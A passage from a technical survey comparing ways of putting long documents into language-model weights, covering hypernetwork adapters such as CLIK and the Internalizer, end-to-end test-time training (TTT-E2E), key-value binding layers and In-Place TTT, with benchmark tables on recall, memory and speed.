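At 2,000 tokens, about four pages, the adapter's advantage over having no document has fallen by more than half. For longer texts, Liu and colleagues built a version that reads in chunks, using each chunk's adapter to help process the next, and trained it on up to 18,000 tokens. On five sets of questions about long documents, it closed 16% to 34% of the gap between having no document and having the full prompt. On meeting summaries, it closed 85%. A summary can still be good when the adapter loses most individual facts, as long as it keeps the main subjects.

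*Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a more elaborate generator, CLIK, based on an approach called parametric flow. CLIK treats the adapter as a grid of small pieces, arranged by layer and by position within the layer. Each piece repeatedly attends to pieces in other layers, to pieces in its own layer, and to the document, until the grid becomes one adapter. When the researchers removed the attention between pieces but kept the network about the same size, the average F1 score on six benchmarks fell from 30.0 to 11.4.

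They also retrained Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE on the same model, Qwen3-4B, and the same web pages, which makes this the cleanest comparison of the three. Their best test uses facts that no model could know. They made two copies of a passage that differed in one invented detail, generated an adapter from each, and asked both the same question. Other questions dealt with fictional subjects, or with passages that contradicted a well-known fact. The table gives percentages of correct answers, where an answer to a contradictory passage counts as correct if it follows the passage. The last column is the average F1 score on the six benchmarks:

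| Qwen3-4B with | Invented detail | Both copies right | Fictional subjects | Contradicted facts | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 16.8 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 43.2 | 22.8 | 44.9 | 37.9 | 13.6 |
| SHINE | 53.2 | 34.9 | 54.6 | 39.0 | 21.2 |
| CLIK | 72.5 | 56.3 | 67.4 | 56.1 | 30.0 |
| Text in the prompt | 93.8 | 88.6 | 91.4 | 84.7 | 50.4 |

The last column is unfair to Doc-to-LoRA. Zhong and colleagues retrained it without the original's instructions to answer briefly, so it gave long answers. F1 penalizes every extra word, and Doc-to-LoRA scored lower than a model with no document. Its SQuAD answers still contained 79% of the reference words, against 90% with the text in the prompt. The invented facts avoid this problem, and on them CLIK still did best and Doc-to-LoRA worst, though even CLIK got both copies right only a little more than half the time.

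In the same tests, the model kept about 96% of its accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions with any of the three kinds of adapter loaded. Charakorn and colleagues found a much larger drop, but they tested a smaller model on questions it could hardly answer without the passage. These results don't establish how often the problem would arise in practice.

CLIK keeps most of its lead with a much smaller training budget. The full version needed 39,000 chip-hours, three times as many as the retrained Doc-to-LoRA. A smaller variant, which generates only the B matrices of the last MLP projection and shares the rest among all documents, needed about 10,000, fewer than either Doc-to-LoRA or SHINE. It reached an average F1 of 26.4 and stores each document in 2.8 MiB, the same size as the KV cache for 20 tokens.

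Compared with a stored cache, an adapter saves memory rather than time. For a text of 2,048 tokens, generating the CLIK adapter took 427 milliseconds and filling the cache took 182. With either one ready, the model started answering a new question within 4 milliseconds. The adapter takes 40.5 MiB and the cache 288 MiB, so a chip serving 32 users with different documents produced 60% more tokens per second with adapters. A cache cut down to its 256 most useful entries is smaller than the CLIK adapter and generates tokens slightly faster, with an average F1 of 39.4, but the software has to choose the entries again for each question. Derehag found a less consistent speed advantage. Doc-to-LoRA was about 20% slower than rereading the documents for every question with one user at a time, and between 9% and 66% faster with 16 users.

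### A 284-billion-parameter target

All these experiments used models with at most 8 billion weights. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) generated adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion. Training a hypernetwork directly against a model of that size would take a lot of compute, so they first trained it against five small models with 1 to 3 billion weights. About nine tenths of the hypernetwork's weights don't depend on the target model. To move to DeepSeek, they added new input and output layers, trained these first, and then trained the whole hypernetwork, which took about three days on 64 H200 chips.

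The hypernetwork learns one task, in which the model receives the instruction "Reproduce the document." and has to write out the text using only the adapter. With the adapter, the model predicted 84.9% of tokens correctly on unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, compared with 63.4% for the unmodified DeepSeek model.

The 84.9% is a teacher-forced score, which means that the model predicts each token given the correct earlier tokens. Suppose the document says that a patient went home on 14 March. If the model is given "The patient went home on" and predicts "12", the test counts one error, replaces "12" with "14" and moves on to the month. In free recall, the model would have to continue from its own mistakes, and one wrong name early in a report could change the rest of the page. If errors fell at random, a model that is right 84.9% of the time would get 20 tokens in a row right only about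 4% of the time. Errors tend to cluster, so the rate would probably be higher for ordinary prose and lower for a list of figures.

The unmodified model's score shows how much of the task can be done without the document. Grammar and stock phrases account for nearly two thirds of the tokens. The adapter removed about 59% of the remaining errors. Devine and colleagues note that names and numbers are often the hardest tokens to store, so they gave wrongly predicted tokens extra weight in training. They don't report how many names and numbers the final adapters got right.

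The Internalizer's accuracy also depends on the length of its training documents. On PDF documents the hypernetwork hadn't seen, accuracy fell from 92.6% at 256 tokens to 80.2% at 4,096, the longest length in training. At 8,192 tokens it was 67.6%, slightly above the unmodified model's 64.5%, and at 16,384 it was 24.6%, far below the unmodified model. Doc-to-LoRA, by contrast, still found the needle in inputs more than 150 times its training length. The Internalizer has to store every token, so each chunk adds a large correction, and it was never trained to add more than eight of them.

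Devine and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the model can answer questions from these adapters. Good reproduction doesn't guarantee that it can, since a cartridge trained in a similar way learned to recite AMD's annual report but could do little else with it. They plan to fine-tune the hypernetwork on question answering next, and expect it to matter most when the document stays in the prompt and the adapter supplements it. This could improve answers but would leave the KV cache as large as before.

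## TTT-E2E: a model pretrained to keep learning as it reads

Doc-to-LoRA and the Internalizer avoid gradient steps on the document by having a second network produce the weight change. TTT-E2E keeps the gradient steps but changes pretraining so that the model starts from weights that improve quickly with a few steps on a new text.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, trained models from scratch to keep learning as they read, the largest with 3 billion weights. Each model attends only to the last 8,000 tokens, so anything it uses from earlier in the text has to come from its updated weights. The model reads a stretch of text, trains on it with the next-token loss, and reads on. This training doesn't require anyone to write questions about the text beforehand. The software restores the original weights before the model starts the next text.

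### A model with no attention

Tandon and colleagues explain the method with a toy model. They took a small transformer with two blocks (a block is an attention layer followed by an MLP) and removed the attention layers. The remaining model processes each token separately, so it can predict the next token only from the current one. After "the patient went", for example, it predicts the next token from "went" alone.

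Gradient steps give this model a memory. It predicts token xₜ from xₜ₋₁, compares the prediction with the token that actually comes next, and updates its weights before moving on:

ℓₜ(W) = −log P(xₜ | xₜ₋₁; W)

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Suppose the text mentions "Mary Stone". The gradient step on that pair raises the probability of "Stone" after "Mary", and the change remains when "Mary" appears again 100 tokens later. So far, this is dynamic evaluation, the method Mikolov and Krause used, with an update after every token.

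The new part is how Tandon and colleagues choose the starting weights W₀. Ordinary training minimizes the loss of a model that never changes:

L_naive(W₀) = (1/T) Σₜ ℓₜ(W₀)

But at the time of use, the model predicts token t with the weights Wₜ₋₁, which have already gone through t − 1 updates. TTT-E2E training therefore minimizes the loss after those updates:

L(W₀) = (1/T) Σₜ ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Tandon and colleagues compared the two losses on texts of 128 tokens. When the toy model started from weights trained with the naive loss, it did only slightly better with the updates than without them. When it started from weights trained with the second loss, it did almost as well as a transformer with full attention, and its predictions kept improving as the text went on.

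The toy example probably makes the naive version look worse than it is. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* had already reported gains from updating an ordinary transformer at test time. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) describes an experiment on books by Rannen-Triki and colleagues, using models with 150 million to 1 billion weights. A model with a 512-token context window, updated every 128 tokens, did as well as a frozen model with a 2,048-token window.

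### Gradients of gradients

To minimize the second loss, the training software needs to know how a change in W₀ affects predictions that the model makes after updating. Two tokens are enough to show the calculation. The first update gives W₁ = W₀ − η ∇ℓ₁(W₀), and the second token's loss is ℓ₂(W₁). By the chain rule, the gradient of that loss with respect to W₀ is

(I − η H₁) ∇ℓ₂(W₁)

Here I is the identity matrix, and H₁ is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ₁, which describe how each slope of the first loss changes when any weight changes. Second derivatives appear because the first update contains the gradient of ℓ₁, so differentiating through the update means differentiating that gradient. H₁ would have a row and a column for every weight, so the software never writes it out and computes only its product with a vector.

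An undated blog post by banyan-god gives numbers for a toy loss with one weight, and the loss (w − 2)² reproduces them. The weight w starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and both tokens have the same loss. The first update moves w to 0.4, where the slope is −3.2. Multiplying this slope by 1 − 0.1 × H₁, with H₁ = 2, gives the exact gradient, −2.56. A common shortcut, the first-order approximation, leaves out H₁ and uses −3.2.

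A second formula shows what this kind of training encourages. For a small step size,

ℓ₂(W₁) ≈ ℓ₂(W₀) − η ∇ℓ₁(W₀) · ∇ℓ₂(W₀)

The last term is large and positive when the same change to the weights would help with both tokens. Training therefore moves W₀ towards values where learning from earlier text also improves predictions of later text. The naive loss contains only the first term, so minimizing it does not have this effect.

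This is a form of meta-learning. Its inner loop takes gradient steps on one text, and its outer loop adjusts the starting weights over many texts. Both loops run during the original training, but only the inner loop runs when someone uses the model.

The two loops can also have different losses. In *Retrievable Gradients* (2026), the inner step trains on raw documents with the next-token loss, while the outer loss measures answers to questions about them:

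minimize over θ and α:  L_QA( θ − α ⊙ Σ g_C(θ) )

Here θ is the starting weights, g_C is the gradient on document C, and α is a separate step size for each weight. The outer loop trains the starting weights so that a step on raw text also improves answers to questions. This addresses the weakness of LIFT and the first cartridges, which memorized text but could not answer questions about it. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) uses the same structure for reasoning. Its inner loop trains a LoRA adapter on several attempts at one problem, and its outer loop rewards a good final solution written with that adapter.

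### From the toy to a working model

Updating after every token creates two problems. Each step depends on the previous one, so a chip can't process the tokens in parallel, and a gradient from one token can be enormous if that token happens to be very surprising. TTT-E2E instead averages the gradients over a batch of b = 1,000 tokens and takes one step:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − (η/b) Σ ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens t in batch i

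A text of 128,000 tokens then takes 128 updates. Larger batches clearly raised the loss, while smaller ones used the hardware inefficiently and made training unstable.

Batches bring back part of the original problem, because the weights stay the same within each one. In the toy model, with batches of 16 tokens, the loss rose through each batch as more of the preceding text was missing from the weights. The poor predictions also produced poor gradients, which made predictions in later batches worse. The attention window of 8,000 tokens is there to cover the text that the weights haven't yet trained on, so it has to be at least as long as a batch.

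Tandon and colleagues update only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the blocks. Updating the attention, normalization or embedding layers in the inner loop made the outer loop unstable. Updating more layers gives the model more room to store the text, but the gradient has to pass back through all of them. In a 24-block model with 760 million weights, updating one or three blocks was not enough to keep pace with full attention as texts got longer. Updating six was enough, and updating twelve did about as well.

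The last addition is a second MLP in each updated block that stays fixed, so that new updates can't overwrite everything the block learned before reading the text. Tandon and colleagues made all the MLPs narrower to keep the total number of weights the same as in the comparison models. They warn that other training setups might call for different choices.

A later experiment supports updating more than one layer. In *GradLev*, Liu and Liu (2026) trained a model with 300 million weights in which only the last MLP changes during use. With an update every 256 tokens, its loss was 2.5726, against 2.5733 for the same design without updates. They also found a way to update after every token while keeping training parallel. A helper network predicts all the necessary gradients at once, and a second loss trains it to predict them correctly. The finished model doesn't need the helper. Updating after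 every token lowered the loss only to 2.5707. Liu and Liu think the gain was small probably because they adapted a single layer.

### Loss up to 128,000 tokens

The main experiment used models with 3 billion weights, trained on 164 billion tokens. Tandon and colleagues first trained each design on web text in pieces of 8,000 tokens. They then fine-tuned separate copies on books at five lengths, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and measured the next-token loss on other books.

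The researchers compared TTT-E2E with full attention and with five designs that need less computation. One used only the 8,000-token window, and another used full attention in one layer out of six. The other three combined the window with a fixed-size memory that the model rewrites as it reads: Mamba 2, Gated DeltaNet, and an earlier form of test-time training in which each layer learns to predict values from keys.

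TTT-E2E had a lower loss than full attention at every length. As the texts grew, its lead stayed about the same, while the other designs fell further behind full attention. The sliding window alone was the worst at 128,000 tokens, and adding the updates made it the best. Both models attend to the same 8,000 tokens, so the improvement must come from the training.

The lead is small in absolute terms. For the model with 760 million weights, the loss on texts of 8,000 tokens was 2.805 with the updates and 2.827 with full attention, so perplexity was about 2% lower with the updates. At that length the window covers the whole text, so the updates help even when attention covers every token. Without the updates, the slightly altered architecture scored 2.825, almost the same as the ordinary transformer.

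Some of the gap between TTT-E2E and the lower-compute designs may come from the fine-tuning. Each training batch holds fewer texts when the texts are longer, which makes the gradients noisier. Beyond 32,000 tokens, the loss of four of the lower-compute designs rose even though they had more text to learn from. Tandon and colleagues attribute the rise to this noise and to the designs' inability to use the extra text.

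The lead over full attention also depends on the tokenizer and model size. Switching from Llama 2's tokenizer to Llama 3's increased it by about 0.01 for the largest models, nearly half the lead measured on the smaller model. The lead shrank as models grew from 125 million to 760 million weights, then declined only slightly at larger sizes. Tandon and colleagues expect that slight decline to disappear in still larger models, but this remains a guess because today's leading models are probably far larger than the biggest one they trained.

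When the model writes a long answer, it also trains on its own output, one step for every 1,000 tokens, so an early mistake could lead to more mistakes. Tandon and colleagues gave their models 8,000 tokens from a book, had them write 8,000 more, and scored the results with an 8-billion-weight Qwen model. By Qwen's scores, the text from TTT-E2E was more predictable than the text from full attention, and about 20 samples looked reasonable to the researchers. Predictable text isn't always good, and these were base models not trained to follow instructions, so the test mainly rules out an obvious collapse in quality.

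### A lead that begins before the first update

Tandon and colleagues also measured the loss at each position in the text. TTT-E2E's lead over full attention came mostly from early tokens and was already present in the first 1,000, before the model had taken its first test-time training step. Up to that point, the two models do the same computation with different weights. Near the end of the text, the difference in loss was small.

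So the updates themselves can't produce the early lead. Tandon and colleagues suggest that it arises because W₀ only has to predict the first batch well, since later batches get weights of their own, while a model with fixed weights has to do well at every position in a long text. The 760-million-weight experiment fits this explanation. When they trained their architecture without updates, the lead almost vanished, so it depends on training the model with updates.

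When someone asks a question after having the model read a long report, the model's performance at the end of the text matters most. TTT-E2E does about as well as full attention there, so its average loss makes it look better than it would be in this situation. That is still a good result for a model that attends to only a sixteenth of the text.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, re-examined the published curves over the first 8,000 tokens, before any text leaves the window. The lead stayed roughly constant there. If the updates were helping the model learn more from the text than attention does, the lead should have grown as text accumulated.

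They also object that the comparison gives TTT-E2E extra memory. The updated MLPs of the 3-billion-weight model take 1.29 GiB for each text, in addition to 2.5 GiB of cache for the window. The total is about 52% more than full attention needs for 8,000 tokens. But the extra memory can't explain the lead in the first 1,000 tokens, because the MLPs contain nothing about the text until the first update.

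Lee and colleagues' models start out worse than ordinary ones but improve faster as they read, a pattern TTT-E2E doesn't show. After every 256 tokens, the model "sleeps", going over those tokens again and rewriting their keys and values. As in TTT-E2E, the original training accounts for how each rewrite affects later predictions, but the model learns its own way of updating instead of following a fixed loss and gradient rule. On code it had not seen before, a 1.2-billion-weight model with three extra passes matched the ordinary model's loss with 2.39 times fewer tokens of context. However, the method takes about four times as long to process a prompt, and it keeps the whole KV cache, so it doesn't solve the memory problem that TTT-E2E addresses.

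### Recall outside the window

Tandon and colleagues also ran needle-in-a-haystack tests on their 3-billion-weight models, after fine-tuning them on texts of 128,000 tokens. In the easiest one, the model has to repeat a passkey hidden in irrelevant text. The table gives the share of correct answers. Its first row is the share of the text that still fits in the 8,000-token window when the question arrives:

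| Passkey test, by length of text | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the text inside the window | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Sliding window, no updates | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| TTT-E2E | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Full attention in one layer of six | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Full attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

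If the passkey can be anywhere in the text, the first row also gives the chance that attention can still reach it. TTT-E2E's scores match that chance almost exactly. At 128,000 tokens, its 8,000-token window covers 0.0625 of the text, and it scored 0.06. The model with the same window and no updates scored 0.07. The updated weights therefore stored almost no information about the passkey that the model could use.

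The two other needle tests gave the same result. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E scored 0.05 and full attention 0.86 when the needle was a number, and 0.03 and 0.64 when it was a long random identifier. Full attention had trouble with the identifier at every length, so that test is hard even with access to the whole text.

The training explains the failure better than lack of space does, since the updated MLPs' roughly 346 million weights, at 4 bytes each, take up about 2,600 times as much space as the raw text. As with the account number in LIFT, the passkey has only a tiny share in the updates. The outer loop adds to the problem because it trained on web pages and books, where useful updates help predict the following pages. Storing a random number from an unrelated sentence doesn't help with that.

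If that explanation is right, a different outer loss might improve recall. Doc-to-LoRA's adapters retained a number from tens of thousands of tokens of text, but its hypernetwork was trained on exactly that task. Tandon and colleagues didn't train TTT-E2E on recall, so their results don't show how much it could learn to retain.

Other designs have had the same problem. *Modular TTT* (2026) tested fast-weight memories in models with up to 1.45 billion weights. The models' loss stayed stable beyond the 4,000 tokens they had trained on, but they couldn't match a Llama model on needle tests, so good next-token prediction evidently doesn't guarantee good recall. The paper calls the memories "not yet reliable exact-recall mechanisms".

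One attempted repair added a small cache with exact attention to a test-time-training model and stored only the tokens that the model predicted poorly. The first version of the paper reported large gains on needle tests, but *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (2026) retracts them. The model has to train on some text before a needle stands out as surprising, so it stored needles from near the beginning at most 1% of the time. Even when the researchers put the needle in the cache themselves, the model recovered only about 0.06 of the needle's 2.30 nats of information (the amount in one choice among ten equally likely options). A repair therefore has to both store the right tokens and retrieve them.

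Tandon and colleagues openly present weak recall as a consequence of designing the method to compress. They compare it to how people remember their first machine learning lecture, still understanding the material years later but forgetting the lecturer's first word. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory*, a post about the same research, compares retrieval to a notepad that will remain useful for details. It also argues that an AI agent's productivity depends mostly on how well it compresses what it has read. The paper's experiments don't test that argument. Apart from finding the hidden strings, they don't require the model to answer questions about the content of a long text or do any work with it.

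The notepad comparison suggests pairing such a model with a search program. The program could keep the original text and put relevant passages into the 8,000-token window, where the model recalled the passkey every time. The updated weights would supply general knowledge of the text, such as who the people are and what it is about. Tandon and colleagues didn't test this combination either.

### Speed and memory when reading

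TTT-E2E does the same amount of work for each token however long the text is. On an H100, it processed a prompt of 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as full attention. NVIDIA reports that it is 35 times as fast at 2 million tokens, but the quality tests stop at 128,000, so this speedup doesn't show how well the model would use such a long text. While the model writes, it runs as fast as an ordinary sliding-window model, except for the time it spends on one training step after every 1,000 tokens.

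The speed advantage applies only to the first reading, because full attention can store its KV cache and reuse it for later questions. Storing TTT-E2E's state should work too, and would take much less space for long texts. In the 3-billion-weight model, full attention needs 320 KiB of cache per token, or 40 GiB for 128,000 tokens. TTT-E2E needs about 3.8 GiB for the window and the updated MLPs together, whatever the length, so it uses more memory than full attention for texts under about 12,000 tokens.

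The memory gap would be narrower if groups of query heads shared keys and values, as in Llama 3. Full attention would then need 10 GiB at 128,000 tokens, and TTT-E2E about 1.9 GiB, roughly a fifth as much.

TTT-E2E is harder to serve to many users at once than an ordinary model, which uses one set of weights for everyone, because each text needs its own copy of the updated MLPs. Lee and colleagues point out that reading these separate copies from memory also slows down text generation, which memory bandwidth already limits.

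### The cost of training

On texts of 8,000 tokens, training TTT-E2E on an H200 chip took 3.4 times as long as training with full attention. On texts of 128,000 tokens it was 1.2 times faster, because full attention needs so much more computation as texts get longer. The slowdown at 8,000 tokens matters more, because all pretraining used texts of that length and fine-tuning on longer texts used only 5% as many tokens.

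Computing gradients of gradients causes much of the slowdown. FlashAttention, the fast attention routine that most developers use, can't do this, so the software has to use a slower method. The outer loop also has to work back through every update, and storing all the intermediate versions of the weights would take too much memory. The software therefore discards some and recomputes them, and this extra work grows with the length of the text.

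Tandon and colleagues propose two remedies but tried neither. One is a new attention routine that supports gradients of gradients. The other is to start from an ordinary pretrained transformer and use meta-learning only for the last part of training, which would also let developers adapt models they already have.

### Replications and larger runs

The second remedy has been tried once outside the original team, on a small scale. The blogger banyan-god added updatable MLPs with 672 million weights to Qwen3-4B and trained it on books at 128,000 tokens, using a single chip with 96 GB of memory. With exact gradients, only about 1,500 tokens fit in that memory. The first-order approximation made the full length possible, but it ignores how a change in W₀ alters the direction of the later updates.

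After 60 training steps, the updates lowered perplexity by 4.6% on texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens and by 6.1% on texts of 32,000, compared with the same model with the updates switched off. This is encouraging, but it comes from one run on about 31 million tokens, while the original experiment used 164 billion. The model had also been trained to rely on the updates, so switching them off was likely to reduce its quality somewhat. A more useful comparison would be with the original Qwen3-4B with the whole text in view, but the post gives no results for that.

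The test-time-training code repository for *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* offers seven trained models for download, including the 3-billion-weight version for 128,000 tokens. Other researchers could run a better check by testing that version on questions about long documents, without repeating the slow pretraining.

In its post, NVIDIA suggested that researchers might find a basic solution to long context in 2026. As of early December, nobody appears to have published a run of TTT-E2E larger than the original. The larger experiments of 2026 used related methods on existing models. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) used a 4-billion-weight model and contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, and Ouyang and colleagues used models of up to 8 billion weights. Both methods compute the training target inside the layers, so the model can update its weights without a backward pass from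 its final output.

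## In-Place TTT: small updates computed inside each layer

Methods that compute the training target inside the layers give each adapted layer its own small training problem, built from vectors the layer has already computed.

### Binding a key to its value

Sun and colleagues developed such layers for language models in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024). Each token produces a query q, a key k and a value v, as in attention. Attention would store k and v in the cache. These layers instead train a small network f to output v when it receives k. The weights W of this network are the fast weights:

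L(W) = ‖f_W(k) − v‖²

W ← W − η ∇L(W)

output = f_W(q)

The gradient step writes the token into W, and the output reads from it. Researchers call this key-value binding. Many versions replace the squared error with the inner-product loss, −f_W(k) · v. The fast weights, W, stay the same size however long the text gets. The matrices that produce q, k and v are slow weights, which don't change while the model reads. The original training sets them with the updates to W running, so that writing to W and reading from it helps the model predict text.

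The simplest f is a single matrix. Suppose it starts at zero, the step size is 1 and the layer uses the inner-product loss. The gradient of −(Wk) · v is −v kᵀ, so each token adds the table v kᵀ to W. Take two tokens with k₁ = (1, 0), v₁ = (3, 0), k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₂ = (0, 5). After both updates, W has the rows (3, 0) and (3, 4). A later token whose query matches the first key, q = (1, 0), gets

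Wq = (3, 3)

The same output follows from the stored keys and values without any training:

(q · k₁) v₁ + (q · k₂) v₂ = 1 × (3, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 5) = (3, 3)

The two calculations always give the same result, because (v kᵀ)q equals (k · q)v. The second is linear attention, which is ordinary attention without the exponential and the division that turn scores into fractions that sum to one. Sun and colleagues proved the equivalence for a single matrix that starts at zero, provided the layer computes all the gradients at the starting weights.

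Such a memory is imprecise. In the example, the query matches the first key exactly, yet the output also contains 60% of the second value. Ordinary attention can avoid this with longer query vectors. If q were 20 times as long, the exponential would give the first token more than 99% of the attention. In linear attention, a longer query scales both contributions equally, so their ratio stays at 1 to 0.6. A long document adds thousands of such overlaps to the same matrix.

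The squared error removes part of the overlap because the layer writes only the error in W's prediction. Before the second update, W predicts (1.8, 0) for k₂. If one step corrects the whole error, the query for the second value then returns it exactly, but the query for the first returns (1.92, 3) because the newer token has partly overwritten the older one. In matched tests on models with 160 and 410 million weights, *Modular TTT* reports almost no difference between the two losses.

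Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni built a more elaborate memory in *Titans* (2025). Here f has several layers, and the update includes momentum and forgetting:

M ← βM + ηG

W ← γW + M

G is the downhill direction for the current token. The momentum M carries part of the earlier updates forward, and γ, slightly below 1, lets old content fade. Behrouz and colleagues treat the gradient as a measure of surprise, since the gradient is small when W already predicts a key-value pair well. The model combines this memory with attention over a limited window and with learned tokens that are the same for every text. *Decision Titan* (2026) summarizes three ways to connect the memory to attention. The memory's output can serve as extra context for attention, scale the attention output, or form a separate layer before attention. Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans works beyond 2 million tokens, but they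 released no code with the paper and left several design choices unclear. *Titans Revisited* (2025) says this made the results difficult to reproduce.

### Evidence against the memorization reading

The usual explanation for these layers is that the gradient steps memorize key-value pairs, which queries then look up. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) tests this explanation, mainly on LaCT, which updates its fast weights once per large chunk of text.

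Extra gradient steps lowered the layer's own loss but made the model's predictions worse, whereas they should have helped if the layer worked by memorizing. Liu and colleagues then retrained LaCT from scratch with the sign of every update reversed, so each step pushed the network away from its target value. Perplexity on books improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. Replacing every query with the token's key, which would cripple ordinary attention, gave 16.18. In a LaCT model that generates images of a scene from new angles, queries and keys also had clearly different distributions, so f received queries unlike anything it had trained on.

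A theorem explains these results. If the last layer of f is a plain matrix, so that f(x) = Wφ(x), then after several tokens the output is

output = W₀ φ(q) + Σᵢ (φ(kᵢ) · φ(q)) gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the downhill direction of the loss at the network's output, which is ηvᵢ for the inner-product loss. The result is again linear attention, with a learned transformation φ applied to keys and queries. Reversing the updates flips the sign of every gᵢ, which the slow weights can offset by learning to produce values with the opposite sign. Momentum only changes how much each value contributes. Extra steps at inference change the attention formula from the one the model trained with, which probably explains why they hurt performance.

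The experiments rule out the idea that fitting the key-value pairs more closely makes a better memory. The fast weights may still hold information about the text, since linear attention also stores key-value pairs, as in the two-token example. But the results weaken the claim that the model "learns" while it reads. In these layers, a gradient step is one way to add an entry to a running sum, using a rule fixed by earlier training. Ten steps on a contract are unlikely to teach the layer more than one step would.

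The theorem covers only key-value binding with a plain matrix as the last layer, so it doesn't apply to TTT-E2E, whose gradients come from the next-token loss. Titans meets the conditions, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it. If the inner layers of f also change during reading, φ changes with them, and the resemblance to ordinary linear attention is weaker.

Updating only the last matrix gave the best result of the LaCT variants, a perplexity of 15.93. Reducing the layer to plain linear attention raised perplexity to 16.80 but made the layer run about 29 times as fast as the original. Depth did not help in *Modular TTT* either. Among models with 160 million weights, the best network with two trainable matrices reached a loss of 3.114, compared with 3.021 for one matrix followed by a simple nonlinear function. The same product can be split into two matrices in many ways, and the effect of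 a gradient step depends on the split, so training has to find a good split as well as the right product.

### Using a matrix the model already has

If one matrix is enough, a trained model already contains suitable ones. Feng, Luo and colleagues at ByteDance and Peking University built on this in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, published in April 2026. Earlier layers with fast weights mostly replaced attention, which meant pretraining a new model. In-Place TTT leaves attention alone and changes the MLP, which in most recent models computes

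z = act(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h)

output = W_down z

Here h is the vector that enters the MLP, act is a nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. W_down becomes the fast weights, and the other matrices stay frozen during use. Doc-to-LoRA changes the same matrix.

The vector z serves as the key. The target v̂ comes from the embeddings of the next few tokens, the vectors with which tokens enter the model. Training learns how to mix these embeddings and a matrix to apply to the mixture. With the inner-product loss, the update after chunk i is

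W⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾ + η Σₜ v̂ₜ zₜᵀ, summed over the tokens t in chunk i

All tokens in a chunk use the same weights, which contain only earlier chunks, and attention covers the text inside the chunk. The sum doesn't depend on W, so the software can compute every chunk's update in parallel and then add them up in order. In tests with a 1.7-billion-weight model, chunks of 512 and 1,024 tokens worked best. Multiplying out the formula gives what the method adds to the MLP's normal output:

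η Σₜ (zₜ · z) v̂ₜ, summed over all tokens in earlier chunks

So In-Place TTT is linear attention over the earlier text, with z as both key and query.

Earlier versions derived the target from the current token. After reading "Mary Stone", such a layer associates "Mary" with "Mary", which doesn't help it predict "Stone" when "Mary" appears again. With the next token as the target, a later "Mary" raises the probability of "Stone". Feng and colleagues prove this for a simplified model with one block, but they assume that unrelated tokens contribute nothing on average. Even if that holds, the contributions of the many unrelated tokens in a long document can still outweigh one useful entry.

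### Qwen3-4B at up to 128,000 tokens

Because the target needs new weights and the rest of the model has to adjust to the updates, Feng and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-4B further. They used about 20 billion tokens of text in pieces of 32,000, and then about 15 billion in pieces of 128,000. The comparison model had the same extra training without the updates. Both took RULER, a benchmark of synthetic tasks such as finding one or several needles, following chains of variables and counting frequent words. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

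| Length of input | Extra training only | Extra training and In-Place TTT |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 96.6 | 96.1 |
| 8K | 94.1 | 95.6 |
| 16K | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| 32K | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| 64K | 74.3 | 78.7 |
| 128K | 74.8 | 77.0 |
| 256K | 41.7 | 43.9 |

The advantage peaked at 4.4 points at 64,000 tokens and then fell to 2.2, although the paper describes it as widening with length. The comparison model scored slightly higher at 128,000 tokens than at 64,000, which suggests that part of the peak is noise. The extra training probably mattered more than the updates. The ordinary instruction-following Qwen3-4B scored 66.0 at 128,000 tokens, nearly 9 points below the comparison model, although the two also differ in other ways.

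The gains on other models were similar. At 64,000 tokens, In-Place TTT raised Llama 3.1 8B from 81.6 to 83.7 and Qwen3-14B from 67.9 to 70.6. YaRN, which adjusts how the model encodes positions, raised Qwen3-14B to 81.3 without any fast weights, and In-Place TTT then added only 1.2 points.

All these models kept full attention, so the fast weights took up memory in addition to the cache. With six adapted layers, as in a later study by another group, Llama 3.1 8B needs 672 MiB of changed weights for each text, as much as the cache for about 5,400 tokens. To test whether the updates can make up for a smaller cache, Feng and colleagues also trained models with 4 billion weights from scratch. At 8,000 tokens, a model with full attention and no updates scored 38.1 on RULER. A model with sliding-window attention scored 9.9 without the updates and 26.8 with them, so the updates recovered more than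 half of the loss from the shorter window.

### The next hidden state as the target

Ouyang and colleagues kept the matrix and the chunked training but changed the target. In their method, TTT-NTP, the target is the vector h that enters the same MLP at the next position, multiplied by a learned matrix. Attention has already put information from the surrounding text into this vector, whereas an embedding represents only the token itself.

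They also tested In-Place TTT under much smaller training budgets, 0.1 to 2 billion tokens depending on the model. The table gives average RULER accuracy for inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens:

| Model | Released model | Extra training only | In-Place TTT | TTT-NTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.8 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 59.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.6 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 86.0 |
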